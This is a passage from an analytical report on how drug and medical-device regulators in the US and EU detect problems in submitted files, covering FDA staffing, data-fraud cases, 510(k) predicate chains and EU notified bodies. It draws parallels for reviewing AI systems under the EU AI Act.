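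Double reading can also be used to estimate what share of problems a team detects. Suppose one team finds 20 problems in a set of files, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 18, so its detection rate is about two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the problems, there were about 30 in total. The teams found 26 between them, so both missed about four.

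Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will catch the obvious problems and may overlook the same subtle ones, so the estimate will usually understate how many problems they both missed. It would still be better than no estimate. The European committee routinely receives two teams' assessments of an application, but nobody appears to have published a count of the problems that the second team found and the first missed.

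### The FDA's staff cuts

The US has a recent example of an agency losing staff. In spring 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but spare reviewers and inspectors. Within days the agency also lost the heads of its Office of New Drugs and of the center that reviews vaccines and gene therapies.

The agency's staffing figures for prescription drug review are more mixed than the headline number. They are in full-time equivalents (2,080 hours of work each) and combine staff paid from fees and from the federal budget.

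| Office | Main work | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs | Clinical and toxicology review | 1,334 | 1,313 | −2% |
| Translational Sciences | Statistics and clinical pharmacology | 581 | 597 | +3% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality | Manufacturing review | 460 | 443 | −4% |
| Surveillance and Epidemiology | Safety after approval | 266 | 268 | +1% |
| Therapeutic Products | Cell and gene therapies | 267 | 300 | +12% |
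| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations | Factory inspections | 155 | 128 | −18% |

By these numbers, the department mostly kept its word about reviewers, at least through September 2025. Factory inspection lost the most, and reviewers cannot make up for that loss by reading the file more closely. The table also doesn't show who left, so an office that replaced a reviewer of twenty years' experience with a beginner would have the same number of staff.

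Hiring also slowed sharply. The FDA had promised the industry 352 new positions over the five years to 2027. It filled 100 in fiscal year 2024 and 24 in 2025. Transfers from within the agency count as hires. The shortage continued into 2026, when Bilodeau reported more than 1,000 open jobs across the agency.

This barely affected the FDA's record on deadlines. The agency met all ten of its review goals for submissions it received in fiscal year 2024. By the end of September 2025, it was meeting eight of ten for fiscal year 2025 submissions, with 1,672 still under review, and it had been on time for every application for a new drug that it had acted on. But the goals measure only whether decisions are on time, so a team that skimmed the summaries would score the same as one that checked every safety dataset.

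The FDA could get a better measure by comparing the hours spent on each file with the safety events that followed, since it already requires everyone in its drug center, nearly 5,000 people, to report how they spend their time. That comparison alone would mislead, because difficult files take more hours and are probably followed by more safety events anyway. The staff cuts partly solve this problem, since some offices lost people for reasons unrelated to the drugs they were reviewing. But with around 50 new drugs a year, researchers would wait a long time for enough withdrawals and warnings to compare. A second team could give an answer much sooner by rereading a sample of files from the offices that lost the most people.

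## Does the structure of a submission change what reviewers find?

What reviewers find depends partly on what the company sends and in what form. If the company's averages hide a danger, two teams reading the same file will both miss it. Drug review allows a rough comparison, because US and European applications follow the same outline but the data behind them differ a great deal.

### Five modules

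Drug companies used to compile a different dossier for each region. According to the guideline from ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules, Japan required a summary called the GAIYO, Europe required expert reports, and the US had its own format. Since the early 2000s companies have used one arrangement, the Common Technical Document, which has five modules:

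1. forms and the proposed label, which differ by region
2. summaries of everything that follows
3. manufacturing and quality
4. reports of laboratory and animal studies
5. reports of studies in people

Module 2 guides reviewers to the more detailed modules. Its clinical overview should be about 30 pages long and its clinical summary between 50 and 400, a small fraction of the whole application.

Suppose a medical officer wants to know whether the heart drug from the earlier example makes people faint. The overview may have one sentence on it. The clinical summary has a table that pools the cases from all the trials, with references to each trial's report in module 5. Each report has its own table and a short account of each serious case, and the datasets are filed under it.

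The FDA receives most of these datasets in a standard format with two layers. One layer holds what the trial staff recorded, for instance that patient 214 fainted on day 40 and stopped taking the drug on day 41. The other is the company's version for analysis, in which a column marks whether the analysis includes patient 214. A reviewer who thinks the company left out the wrong patients can change that mark and rerun the analysis. Because the format is standard, the reviewer can reuse the same program on the next application.

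In its guidance on the format, the FDA promises easier reviews and communication with companies, but it doesn't promise that reviewers will find more. Nobody appears to have compared the safety of drugs from before and after the change.

The pyramid also has a drawback, since the company writes the summaries and a hurried reader may never read the material beneath them. In the Vioxx application, Merck's pooled table did not show the imbalance that the medical officer saw in the six-week trials.

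### What European assessors do without

The EU uses the same five modules, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2022) described its clinical assessment as based mainly on summaries and study reports. Companies often submit individual patient records as PDF listings, and EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* acknowledges that this can hinder analysis. To recount the patients who stopped early, an assessor would have to extract the rows from thousands of pages.

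The agency can ask for the electronic data but does not get them by default, Rueckbeil told patient and doctor groups in *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (2024). The US, Japanese and Chinese agencies all require the data, according to Busa, writing for PHUSE, an association of people who analyse clinical data.

If the FDA's re-analysis often exposed fatal flaws, the agency would often refuse drugs that Europe approves, but it rarely does. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2020) compared the two agencies' decisions on new drugs from 2014 to 2016 and found that they agreed more than 90 percent of the time. But companies tend to submit the same trials to both agencies, so European patients may be benefiting from the FDA's re-analysis, or from a company's knowledge that the FDA will do one. The agencies could also agree on approval but differ over a warning on the label.

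EMA has run a pilot since 2022 in which companies voluntarily submit electronic data. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five procedures. Of the participants who answered its survey, 83 percent saw added value for the assessment and 93 percent for choosing which trial sites to inspect. They reported that they could settle some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company, and that the data were most useful for complicated files and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks.

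These figures measure opinion. According to EMA (2024), the team sent the survey to 60 recipients, including companies, and a little over 60 percent replied, so the 83 percent rests on a few dozen answers at most. The report doesn't count the problems that assessors found in the data and would otherwise have missed. Companies also take part voluntarily, and one with something to hide is unlikely to do so.

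The pilot showed that few assessors knew the data standards well and that the network needed more statistical programmers. EMA therefore suggested running a few simple, standard analyses on every file and saving deeper work for selected ones. In *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, Psarelli (2025) mentioned complex dossiers and those where the company isn't cooperating as candidates for the deeper work.

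By December 2025 the pilot had taken in thirteen procedures, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). The EU's new pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Companies will then have to send study data electronically with applications for new drugs. The law also cuts the time for scientific assessment from 210 days to 180, as DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) sets out, so European assessors will have more to examine and less time to do it. EMA expects the data to save time, and they might for assessors who already know how to use them.

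### Copied blood curves

The clearest evidence that the form of the data matters comes from generic drugs. A generic company gives a few dozen volunteers both its own version and the original, usually some days apart, and measures how much of the drug is in their blood over the next hours or days. It doesn't repeat the large trials. The two versions count as equivalent if the confidence intervals for the ratios of peak level and total exposure fall within 0.80 to 1.25. Contract laboratories do much of this work, and a failed study costs their client money, so they have a motive to manipulate the results.

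Ren (2026), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, a presentation by an FDA official, describes a case in which a laboratory dosed its volunteers in two groups, one week apart. The generic's peak level was 2.86 times that of the original in the first group and 0.32 times in the second. These ratios are close to inverses of each other (1/0.32 is about 3.1), as one would expect if someone had swapped the samples in one group. Such a swap pulls the overall average back towards 1.

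FDA staff also found volunteers whose blood curves were nearly identical at every time point. If each of the 86 volunteers took both drugs, the study produced 172 curves and 14,706 possible pairs. That is too many to compare by eye, but a computer can compare them all in seconds if it has the numbers. Inspectors later found a notebook at the laboratory that listed the matching pairs.

The FDA then looked at every application that relied on the laboratory. As a control, it used other laboratories' results for the same drugs, which didn't show the pattern. Some drugs had failed at another laboratory with more volunteers, then passed at this one with fewer. The agency rejected the laboratory's studies, required companies to repeat them elsewhere, and downgraded the ratings of generics it had already approved, so that pharmacists would no longer treat them as interchangeable with the original.

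In another of Ren's cases, two companies had used the same laboratory to test how a drug passes through skin. A curve from donor 15 in one company's study matched a curve from donor 8 in the other's at every point. No reviewer could have found the problem by reading only one of the applications.

Data analysis can also reveal more than an inspection. FDA slides describe a similar case in which inspectors gave a laboratory only the middle of three ratings, which lets it correct its faults voluntarily. Software then detected many overlapping curves, and the agency recommended that companies repeat all the studies done there.

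Software has limits too, because different people's curves for the same drug naturally resemble each other, and there is no agreed threshold at which resemblance proves copying. A careful forger can also hide copying by adding random variation. Some tampering happens before there are any numbers to copy, and detecting it can require the physical samples. In *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns*, FDA scientists remeasured 2,392 plasma samples from a suspect study. Their results suggested that the laboratory had changed the volume of plasma it analysed, probably to lower the generic's apparent peak.

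*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials*, by Fuglsang, describes two screening programs that regulators had used widely but never published, and argues that agencies' ordinary assessment methods do not address such manipulation at all. Before the FDA had tools of this kind, a laboratory could manipulate a lot of data without being caught. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that about 100 drugs had won approval at least partly on tests by Cetero's Houston laboratory before the FDA concluded, partly from records in the laboratory's file boxes, that the laboratory's studies from April 2005 to August 2009 might be worthless.

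Ren lists six contract laboratories that the FDA has publicly flagged since 2011. An FDA official told RAPS that such cases are uncommon relative to the number of generics approved. That may be true, but the comparison includes only detected fraud.

A medical journal's experience gives some idea of how much fraud summaries can hide. Carlisle (2021), an editor at *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 trials submitted to the journal. He judged that 44 percent of the 153 trials with individual patient records contained false data, compared with 2 percent of the trials without them. The journal didn't choose at random which researchers had to supply records, so suspicion explains some of the gap, and Carlisle may have misjudged some trials. Drug companies also have more to lose from fraud than most authors. Even so, selection alone probably doesn't explain a twentyfold difference.

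In the model of missed problems, patient-level data make more problems visible, and software helps reviewers find a larger share of the visible ones.

### Zolgensma and the missing notebook

The FDA approved Zolgensma in May 2019 without catching false data in the application. Zolgensma is a gene therapy for children under two with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

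The application included manipulated results from an animal test of potency, meaning how strongly a given batch of the product works. Reviewers learned of the manipulation on 28 June, about five weeks after the approval, because the developer, Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told them. AveXis had known before the approval, as Dyer (2019) reported in the *BMJ*. According to TechNewsLit, an internal FDA report concluded that the company knew in March 2019 and that a prompt warning could have delayed the approval while the agency investigated.

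Novartis (2019) pointed out that AveXis had come forward voluntarily, and AveXis (2019) said it had stopped using the test in June 2018. Both the company and the FDA maintained that the therapy was safe and effective, and the FDA found no sign of manipulation in the clinical trials or the other potency tests. The case is therefore evidence that trained reviewers can read false results in a very closely watched application without noticing, but not that the review let a dangerous product through.

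More careful reading might not have helped because, in the model's terms, the problem wasn't visible in the file. Screening can catch carelessly invented data, and FDA slides on generic drugs give examples from animal studies, such as the same data appearing for different species. But if someone changes a few numbers to other plausible ones, nothing in the table looks odd. The change shows only when somebody compares the table with the laboratory's original records, which stay with the company.

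Inspectors can make that comparison, but only for the records they choose to open. The only others who can make it are the company's employees, who know the most but in this case kept quiet for more than three months. A legal duty to report doubts about submitted data, with a penalty larger than the cost of a delayed launch, would probably have helped the Zolgensma review more than another toxicologist.

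EMA has also been testing animal data in machine-readable form. By the end of 2025 it had received such data with 27 applications and analysed the data from 15 of them. It was due to report its findings in 2026. These should show whether assessors find the format convenient, but to learn whether it helps them detect falsified results, EMA would have to plant some in the data.

### Complete files

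Regulators have put more effort into getting complete files than into getting revealing ones. Their bluntest tool is the FDA's refusal to file an application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reviewed the refusal letters that the FDA sent between 2008 and 2017, about 100 in all, covering roughly 4 percent of applications. Most of the reasons given were gaps in the evidence on safety, effectiveness or quality rather than formatting problems, so the filing check is partly a scientific assessment. The study examined only what the letters contained and how often companies disclosed them, so it can't show whether refusals kept any harmful drug off the market.

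Problems with device submissions used to emerge after filing. By 2010, FDA reviewers were asking for more information on most 510(k) submissions, which argue that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Companies blamed the reviewers for changing their demands. For its July 2011 *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program*, the agency examined a sample of these requests. It attributed more than 80 percent of them to poor submissions, which lacked things as basic as an adequate description of the device, and conceded that a small share had been inappropriate. That share is probably too low, because the FDA was judging its own requests. The analysis also dealt only with delay.

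The agency responded with acceptance checklists and later with an electronic template, eSTAR, which has been required for nearly all 510(k) submissions since October 2023. eSTAR is a PDF form that changes with the applicant's answers. If the maker of an infusion pump indicates that a part touches the patient, the form opens a section on whether the material is safe for the body, and the form stays marked as incomplete until the maker fills in that section. Reviewers find the same information in the same place in every eSTAR submission.

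A template can ensure that a pump's risk analysis is included, but not that it covers the right hazards. It may also make reviewers less likely to ask about anything it has no box for, because a fully completed form looks finished. No published study appears to have compared recalls of devices submitted through the template with recalls of earlier devices.

In 2012, the FDA added a mid-review call and a late-cycle meeting with companies to its review of new drugs. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy, evaluated the program for the agency and found that a larger share of applications won approval in the first cycle than before, and that companies and reviewers valued the contact. Breakthrough drugs arrived in the same years and would have raised the approval rate on their own. The higher rate could also mean that companies fixed problems in time, or that they had more chances to persuade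 reviewers.

All of these reforms were judged by speed, approvals or satisfaction. EMA likewise counts fewer questions to companies as a benefit of raw data, but reviewers may ask fewer questions because the file answered them or because they didn't think to ask. Complete files should improve safety indirectly if they free reviewers from chasing documents, since the patent examiners with more hours per application made more of the difficult checks. This requires the agency to let reviewers spend the saved time on review instead of shortening the deadline.

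### Files that argue from an earlier product

Some files, such as 510(k) submissions, are structured around a comparison. The maker has to show that its device has the same intended use as a legally marketed device, the predicate, and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new kind of safety question. Reviewers can therefore miss a fault that both devices share, such as a sticking dose key.

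Small differences can also add up. If each device may deviate from its predicate by 5 percent on some measure, ten generations of clearances allow a total deviation of 63 percent, even if all ten files are truthful. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, which the maker recalled in 2010 because so many patients needed a second operation. The chain of predicates went back more than five decades and included designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

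At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the 510(k) route for clearing devices. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the committee concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, because it compares new devices with earlier ones (predicates), most of which never had such an evaluation. It recommended designing a new system instead of modifying this one. It did not claim that the devices on sale were unsafe, and said that nobody had the data to determine whether they were.

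The device industry dismissed the report, and the FDA replied that it did not think the route should be eliminated. There is a reasonable case for keeping it. Equivalence to a pump that hospitals have used for fifteen years is evidence that no new trial can supply, and concentrating on what has changed is a sensible use of scarce reviewers. Recall counts on their own don't show that a cleared device is more likely to fail than an approved one. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 71 percent of the devices in the most serious recalls of 2005 to 2009 had come through 510(k) clearance, but far more devices take that route than premarket approval.

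Two studies from 2023 made a more informative comparison, among cleared devices only. Everhart, Sen and colleagues linked about 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018 to later recalls. Around 11 percent had a recall in one of the two more serious classes, and the history of a device's predicates, including their own recalls, helped to predict which devices these were. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues found that devices whose predicates had been in the most serious class of recall were 6.4 times as likely as others to have such a recall themselves (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

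Some of that ratio must come from the kind of device. Infusion pumps and ventilators can fail fatally in more ways than tongue depressors can, and their predicates are pumps and ventilators too. A recall can also concern one bad production batch, which leaves no fault for the new device to inherit. And a maker may name a recalled predicate precisely because the new version fixes the fault.

The result is useful to reviewers even if the cause is uncertain. FDA researchers who tried to predict drug warnings found little in the facts available at approval that helped. For devices, a fact that anyone can look up when the file arrives separates riskier products from safer ones. The FDA moved in this direction in September 2023, with draft advice that makers should choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. A stricter rule would put the predicate's complaints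 and recalls in the file and have the maker explain for each fault why the new device doesn't share it.

AI developers make the same kind of argument when they show that a new version scores no worse than the last. If a company does this for every update, the comparisons depend on how well the first version was tested, and small losses can accumulate as they did with the hip implants. Periodically retesting against a fixed standard would detect these losses.

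### What would count as patient-level data for AI

A technical file under the EU AI Act must describe the test results and the training data, and a notified body can ask for much of the underlying material. Drug review suggests which of that material is worth having from the start.

| In drug and device review | In an AI file | What a reviewer could find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level data | Evaluation logs: every test input, output and score, with the model version and date | Groups for whom the system fails, and tests the developer left out of the average |
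| Trial protocol and list of patients | The test set and how the developer assembled it | Test cases that also appear in the training data, or that look nothing like real use |
| Complaints and recalls of the predicate | Incident records from earlier versions and pilot use | Known faults that the new version may share |
| Stored plasma samples | Access to the system itself | Logged results that nobody can reproduce |

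Suppose the developer of the program that ranks job applicants reports that it agreed with expert recruiters on 90 percent of 1,000 test applications. A reviewer with the log might find that it agreed with them on 95 percent of the 800 applications from men but only 70 percent of the 200 from women. The reported average would still be correct and would pass any check of completeness.

Logs have the same weakness as Zolgensma's potency data, because the developer writes them. The developer could run a test twenty times and submit only the best run. The FDA expects study records to be original, made at the time of the work, and traceable to a person, and the same principles suit AI testing. If the test software automatically records every run, the developer would at least have to delete bad results deliberately, and an auditor might notice.

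Running the system again is the stronger check, and it takes far less work for AI than for drugs. FDA scientists had to develop a laboratory method before they could remeasure 2,392 plasma samples. A reviewer with access to the ranking program could rerun a few hundred logged tests in an hour and add some that the developer has never seen. For most systems, the reviewer would only need to submit inputs and read the outputs. This doesn't require the model's internal parameters, which the AI Act lets a notified body examine only as a last resort.

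Standard formats also matter. The FDA can screen many generics because companies submit drug concentrations in a layout its software can read. The Act prescribes what an AI file must contain but not the layout of its logs, so each reviewer may have to write new code for each developer or, more likely, read the summary instead. Test data often include personal information, such as real job applications, but this obstacle is manageable. EMA reported no data protection incidents from sharing patients' records among national agencies in the period its pilot report covers.

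The FDA found the duplicated skin tests because it held both companies' files. In the EU, many different notified bodies will hold AI files, or the developers will hold them under internal control. If one contractor supplied the same invented test results for two hiring programs, no reviewer would see both files unless a market surveillance authority happened to request them.

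## What happens when private bodies do the reviewing?

Notified bodies have certified medical devices for the EU market since the 1990s, and their record with technical files long predates AI. The files and assessments are confidential, so most of the evidence about that record comes from a scandal, undercover reporters and counts of certificates. In a smaller US program, private reviewers advise the FDA, which publishes how often it disagrees with them.

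### How a company gets its assessor

According to TOPRA (2019), a professional society for regulatory affairs, each EU government appoints an authority for medical devices, which designates notified bodies. Under the directive that governed devices until 2021, a body had to be independent, employ enough scientific staff to judge the devices it took on, and carry liability insurance. Manufacturers could then, and still can, apply to any body designated for their kind of device, in any member state. The manufacturer signs a contract and pays the fee, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. A company in Spain can therefore hire a body in Slovakia, supervised by the Slovak authority, and sell to hospitals in Sweden.

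The model of missed problems used earlier for drugs shows how letting companies choose their reviewer can weaken scrutiny. Suppose seven of ten bodies find 80 percent of the visible problems and the other three find 30 percent. If companies choose at random, the average detection rate is 65 percent, and 14.4 percent of approved products have a serious problem. If every company with a faulty product goes to one of the lenient bodies, the strict bodies catch no problems, the detection rate falls to 30 percent, and the share of approved products with a serious problem rises to 17.5 percent.

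A company refused by one body can also apply to another. If each body has a 60 percent chance of catching a particular flaw, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of three will miss it. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation makes this harder, because a company must now tell a new body about earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. But the company can still ask several bodies about price and requirements before applying to any of them.

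Companies also have reasons to want a strict assessor, since a recall costs far more than a certificate. An assessor that lets a dangerous product through may lose its designation. Those incentives are weakest for a manufacturer that is already cheating, as the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was.

### Industrial silicone

The breast implant manufacturer PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards in implants that thousands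 of women had received.

The law required TÜV Rheinland to review two sets of documents. One covered the manuals, procedures and records of the quality system. The other was a design dossier on the implant, which became compulsory after the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003. Such documents describe the product a company commits to making. A careful reader can judge whether the gel in the dossier is safe, but won't learn that the factory is using a different one, just as Zolgensma's file didn't show that its potency data were false.

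The fraud may well have been visible in the accounts. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received the implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed it. For example, a factory that made 100,000 implants of 300 grams each would need 30 tonnes of gel, so if its invoices showed only ten tonnes of the approved kind, most of the implants would contain something else.

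Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and lost twice. The German appeal court held that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling a device, and that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records, although the directive allowed it to do all of these. But once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judges described this as "a duty to be alert".

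This rule is a problem because the optional checks are a main source of such evidence. A body that reads only what the manufacturer gives it will seldom have grounds for suspicion, so it will seldom have to look further.

The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, which contradicted the German appeal court. But it left national law to decide whether those people can claim damages from a careless body. National courts had already disagreed on this. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected every claim, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A few months after the EU ruling, the German federal court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

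The 2017 Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product, but the AI Act does not require any audit to be unannounced. The AI equivalent of PIP's fraud would be a developer submitting one version of a system for review and selling another. An assessor could check for this by sending the same few hundred inputs to both versions, as long as it accessed the one on sale as an ordinary customer would.

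*Silicone breast implants in the Netherlands* (2018) reports that after the scandal RIVM, a Dutch government institute, tested implants in its laboratory and evaluated the technical files of ten other manufacturers. The institute found shortcomings in the files, and from June 2016 the manufacturers worked with their notified bodies to correct them. A gap in a file does not mean that the implant is dangerous. But since a notified body has to read the file for every device in the highest risk class, the bodies had presumably either missed the shortcomings or accepted them. RIVM's evaluation is one of the few times a public agency has reread files that private reviewers had passed.

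### Files that a reviewer should have refused

Journalists have tested notified bodies more directly, by inventing bad devices and asking for certificates. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* made up a metal-on-metal hip called the Changi TMH, based on an implant that had been recalled worldwide. Their dossier openly included test results showing that the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body. They presented it to 14 of the EU's 70 or more notified bodies, in five countries, and asked for quotations. The design still passed as acceptable for use in patients, according to the *BMJ*'s press release, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012).

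Prices ran from €2,750 to €50,000, and the bodies competed on price, speed and success rates. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, and many could not say what form one should take. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application, which EU rules did not allow. A Hungarian body told the reporters that its clients rarely failed. An official at a Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and later defended the body's conduct as fully legal.

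The reporters also went to Seoul, where they found an organisation that certified products for the European market and belonged to the same group as two consultancies (Cohen, 2012, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, *BMJ*). The consultancies helped manufacturers prepare for certification, so one part of the group could earn money by helping to get a file through another part's review.

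Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch television program *Radar*, ran the second test. She had met women with severe injuries from vaginal mesh, a plastic implant meant to hold the pelvic organs in place, but the Dutch government told her it had received no complaints. So her team took the netting from a bag of mandarins, called it a new mesh and went to notified bodies with a hidden camera, as she recalls in *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

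Schouten's file included a fake literature review. In 2015 an Austrian notified body saw "no problem" with approving the netting, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*, and she nearly got a certificate. The test became widely known in 2018, when it inspired ICIJ's Implant Files investigation.

Two such cases are weak evidence of how notified bodies usually behave. If each counts as one bad file that a reviewer passed, two passes out of two are consistent with bodies passing such files anywhere from 16 to 100 percent of the time. That range also depends on the journalists having picked bodies at random, which they probably did not, and a test in which every body refused would have been less newsworthy. Most of the 14 bodies in the hip test only gave quotations, and a body with a salesperson eager for a contract may also have an assessor who would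 have rejected the file after reading it.

Still, the hip test adds to the planted-error experiments on peer reviewers, because the reporters made the danger obvious and wanted to know whether anyone would refuse the business.

An authority could run a better version by sending the same flawed file, without warning, to every notified body designated for that kind of device. It would then know which ones missed the flaw and could inspect those first.

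### Inspecting the notified bodies

Until 2013 a notified body answered mainly to the authority of its own country, which might have been reluctant to discipline a local employer. After the PIP scandal the EU introduced joint inspections, in which officials from the Commission and other member states inspect a notified body alongside the national authority. At the same time the Commission urged notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced.

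The number of bodies then fell by about half, from more than 70 in 2012 to 39 in March 2023. The 2017 Regulation made every body apply again under stricter criteria, and some firms may have left because they could not meet them. But the UK's departure from the EU also removed the British bodies, and other firms may have left because the work no longer paid, so the fall does not measure how many bodies were bad.

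Recall data give a rough idea of whether devices were less safe under the old system. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2016) followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 that companies sold in Europe before the US, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of the 77 that reached the US first. After the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, the rate for devices sold first in Europe was 2.9 times as high (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

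Those figures compare two systems that differ in more than who does the reviewing. At the time, European law required a device to be safe and to work as the manufacturer claimed, whereas for the riskiest devices the FDA also wanted evidence that patients benefited. Companies may also have launched their most experimental products in Europe because they expected easier entry there. For example, European patients were the first to receive Trilucent, a breast implant filled with soybean oil that sometimes went rancid, according to ICIJ's *How lobbying blocked European safety checks for dangerous medical implants*.

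Americans, on the other hand, waited longer for devices that worked. Of the 27 devices with European approval examined in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014), only 7 also had FDA approval, and the lag between the two markets was three to seven years. Serious recalls are common among high-risk devices in any case. A *JAMA* study described in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) found that more than a third of the high-risk treatment devices approved over the last decade had a serious recall, and that few consistent features distinguished them beforehand.

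Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the evidence that notified bodies review. Wild and colleagues had to rely on Austrian insurance assessments instead, because the clinical data behind the certificates were not public. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, reports that British researchers asked the makers of 192 devices with safety alerts for their evidence and the name of the approving body, and four makers provided the information. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an e-mail in which a notified body explained its refusal by saying that it was working on behalf of the manufacturer and that the clinical data were commercially sensitive.

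### Too few bodies, long waits

The 2017 Regulation tightened the requirements for both devices and notified bodies, and nearly every device already on sale above the lowest risk class needed a new certificate. The system soon had too little capacity. The official figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey that all the notified bodies answered. By 28 February 2026, 52 bodies were designated under the Regulation, and they had received 31,902 applications and issued about 18,000 certificates.

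The difference between those numbers overstates the queue, since the applications include withdrawn ones and 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate. But the waits are still long. Among the bodies that had issued certificates for devices that need both a product and a quality system certificate, 51 percent took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, 31 percent took 19 to 24 months, and 10 percent took more than two years.

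Much of that time passes at the manufacturer. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a Portuguese technology institute's summary of the 2025 survey, attributes 58 percent of the time to the manufacturer and 42 percent to the notified body. In a 15-month procedure, the body would therefore have the file for a little over six months. That is about as long as the FDA takes to review its riskiest devices, an average of 181 days excluding time spent waiting for the company. Submissions often arrive incomplete, which is one reason for the delays. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies considered more than half of the submissions they received complete.

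The bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3 percent. The most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's designation (30 percent of the reasons given) and that the application was incomplete (25 percent). Other applicants had misclassified the device or followed the wrong procedure. None of the survey's named categories is a safety problem, though some bodies mentioned unmet requirements or unresolved faults under "other". So after five years, the public statistics still don't show how many dangerous devices this expensive reform has stopped.

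In 2023 the EU responded to the backlog by extending certificates from the old system, which were due to expire by May 2024. The new deadlines are the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, as long as the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time. Some devices will therefore stay on sale under the old rules until 18 years after the PIP fraud came to light.

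Certification has also slowed. The notified bodies' association counted 16,453 certificates at the end of 2025, up 45 percent in a year, whereas the total had roughly doubled in 2024, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. In May 2026 the Commission adopted a regulation meant to make notified bodies handle assessments more consistently. The consultancy I3CGlobal, in its guide *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, expects the regulation to affect timelines and budgets. The Commission also proposed a broader revision in December 2025 that would, among other things, end the fixed five-year limit on certificates. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it.

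A shortage of reviewing bodies changes the incentives described earlier. When 14 bodies compete to review one hip implant, the manufacturer has the stronger position. When thousands of manufacturers queue for 52 bodies, a body can easily replace a difficult client, so it has less reason to be lenient. But it also has less reason to work quickly or charge low fees, and small companies may give up on useful devices. In about ten years, the EU went from overseeing these bodies too loosely to having too few of them, and it still has no measure of whether the remaining ones find more problems.

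The same bodies must also review the AI in medical devices from August 2028, between the two deadlines for the old device certificates. A body already behind on hip implants and heart valves will have to find staff for AI files in the same months.

### Private reviewers who answer to the FDA

In 1997, the US Congress created a program of outside reviewers to relieve the FDA of simpler work. A manufacturer seeking 510(k) clearance can take its file to an accredited private organisation, which reviews it and recommends whether to clear the device. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. High-risk devices, permanent implants and life-supporting equipment do not qualify. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, much as in Europe, but the FDA makes the final decision.

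Few companies use the FDA's third-party review program for 510(k) files. Outside reviewers handled 9.3 percent of these files in 2008 and 2.4 percent in 2020 (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, 2023). In fiscal year 2025 the FDA accepted 67 files from outside reviewers, about 2 percent of the roughly 3,000 submitted each year.

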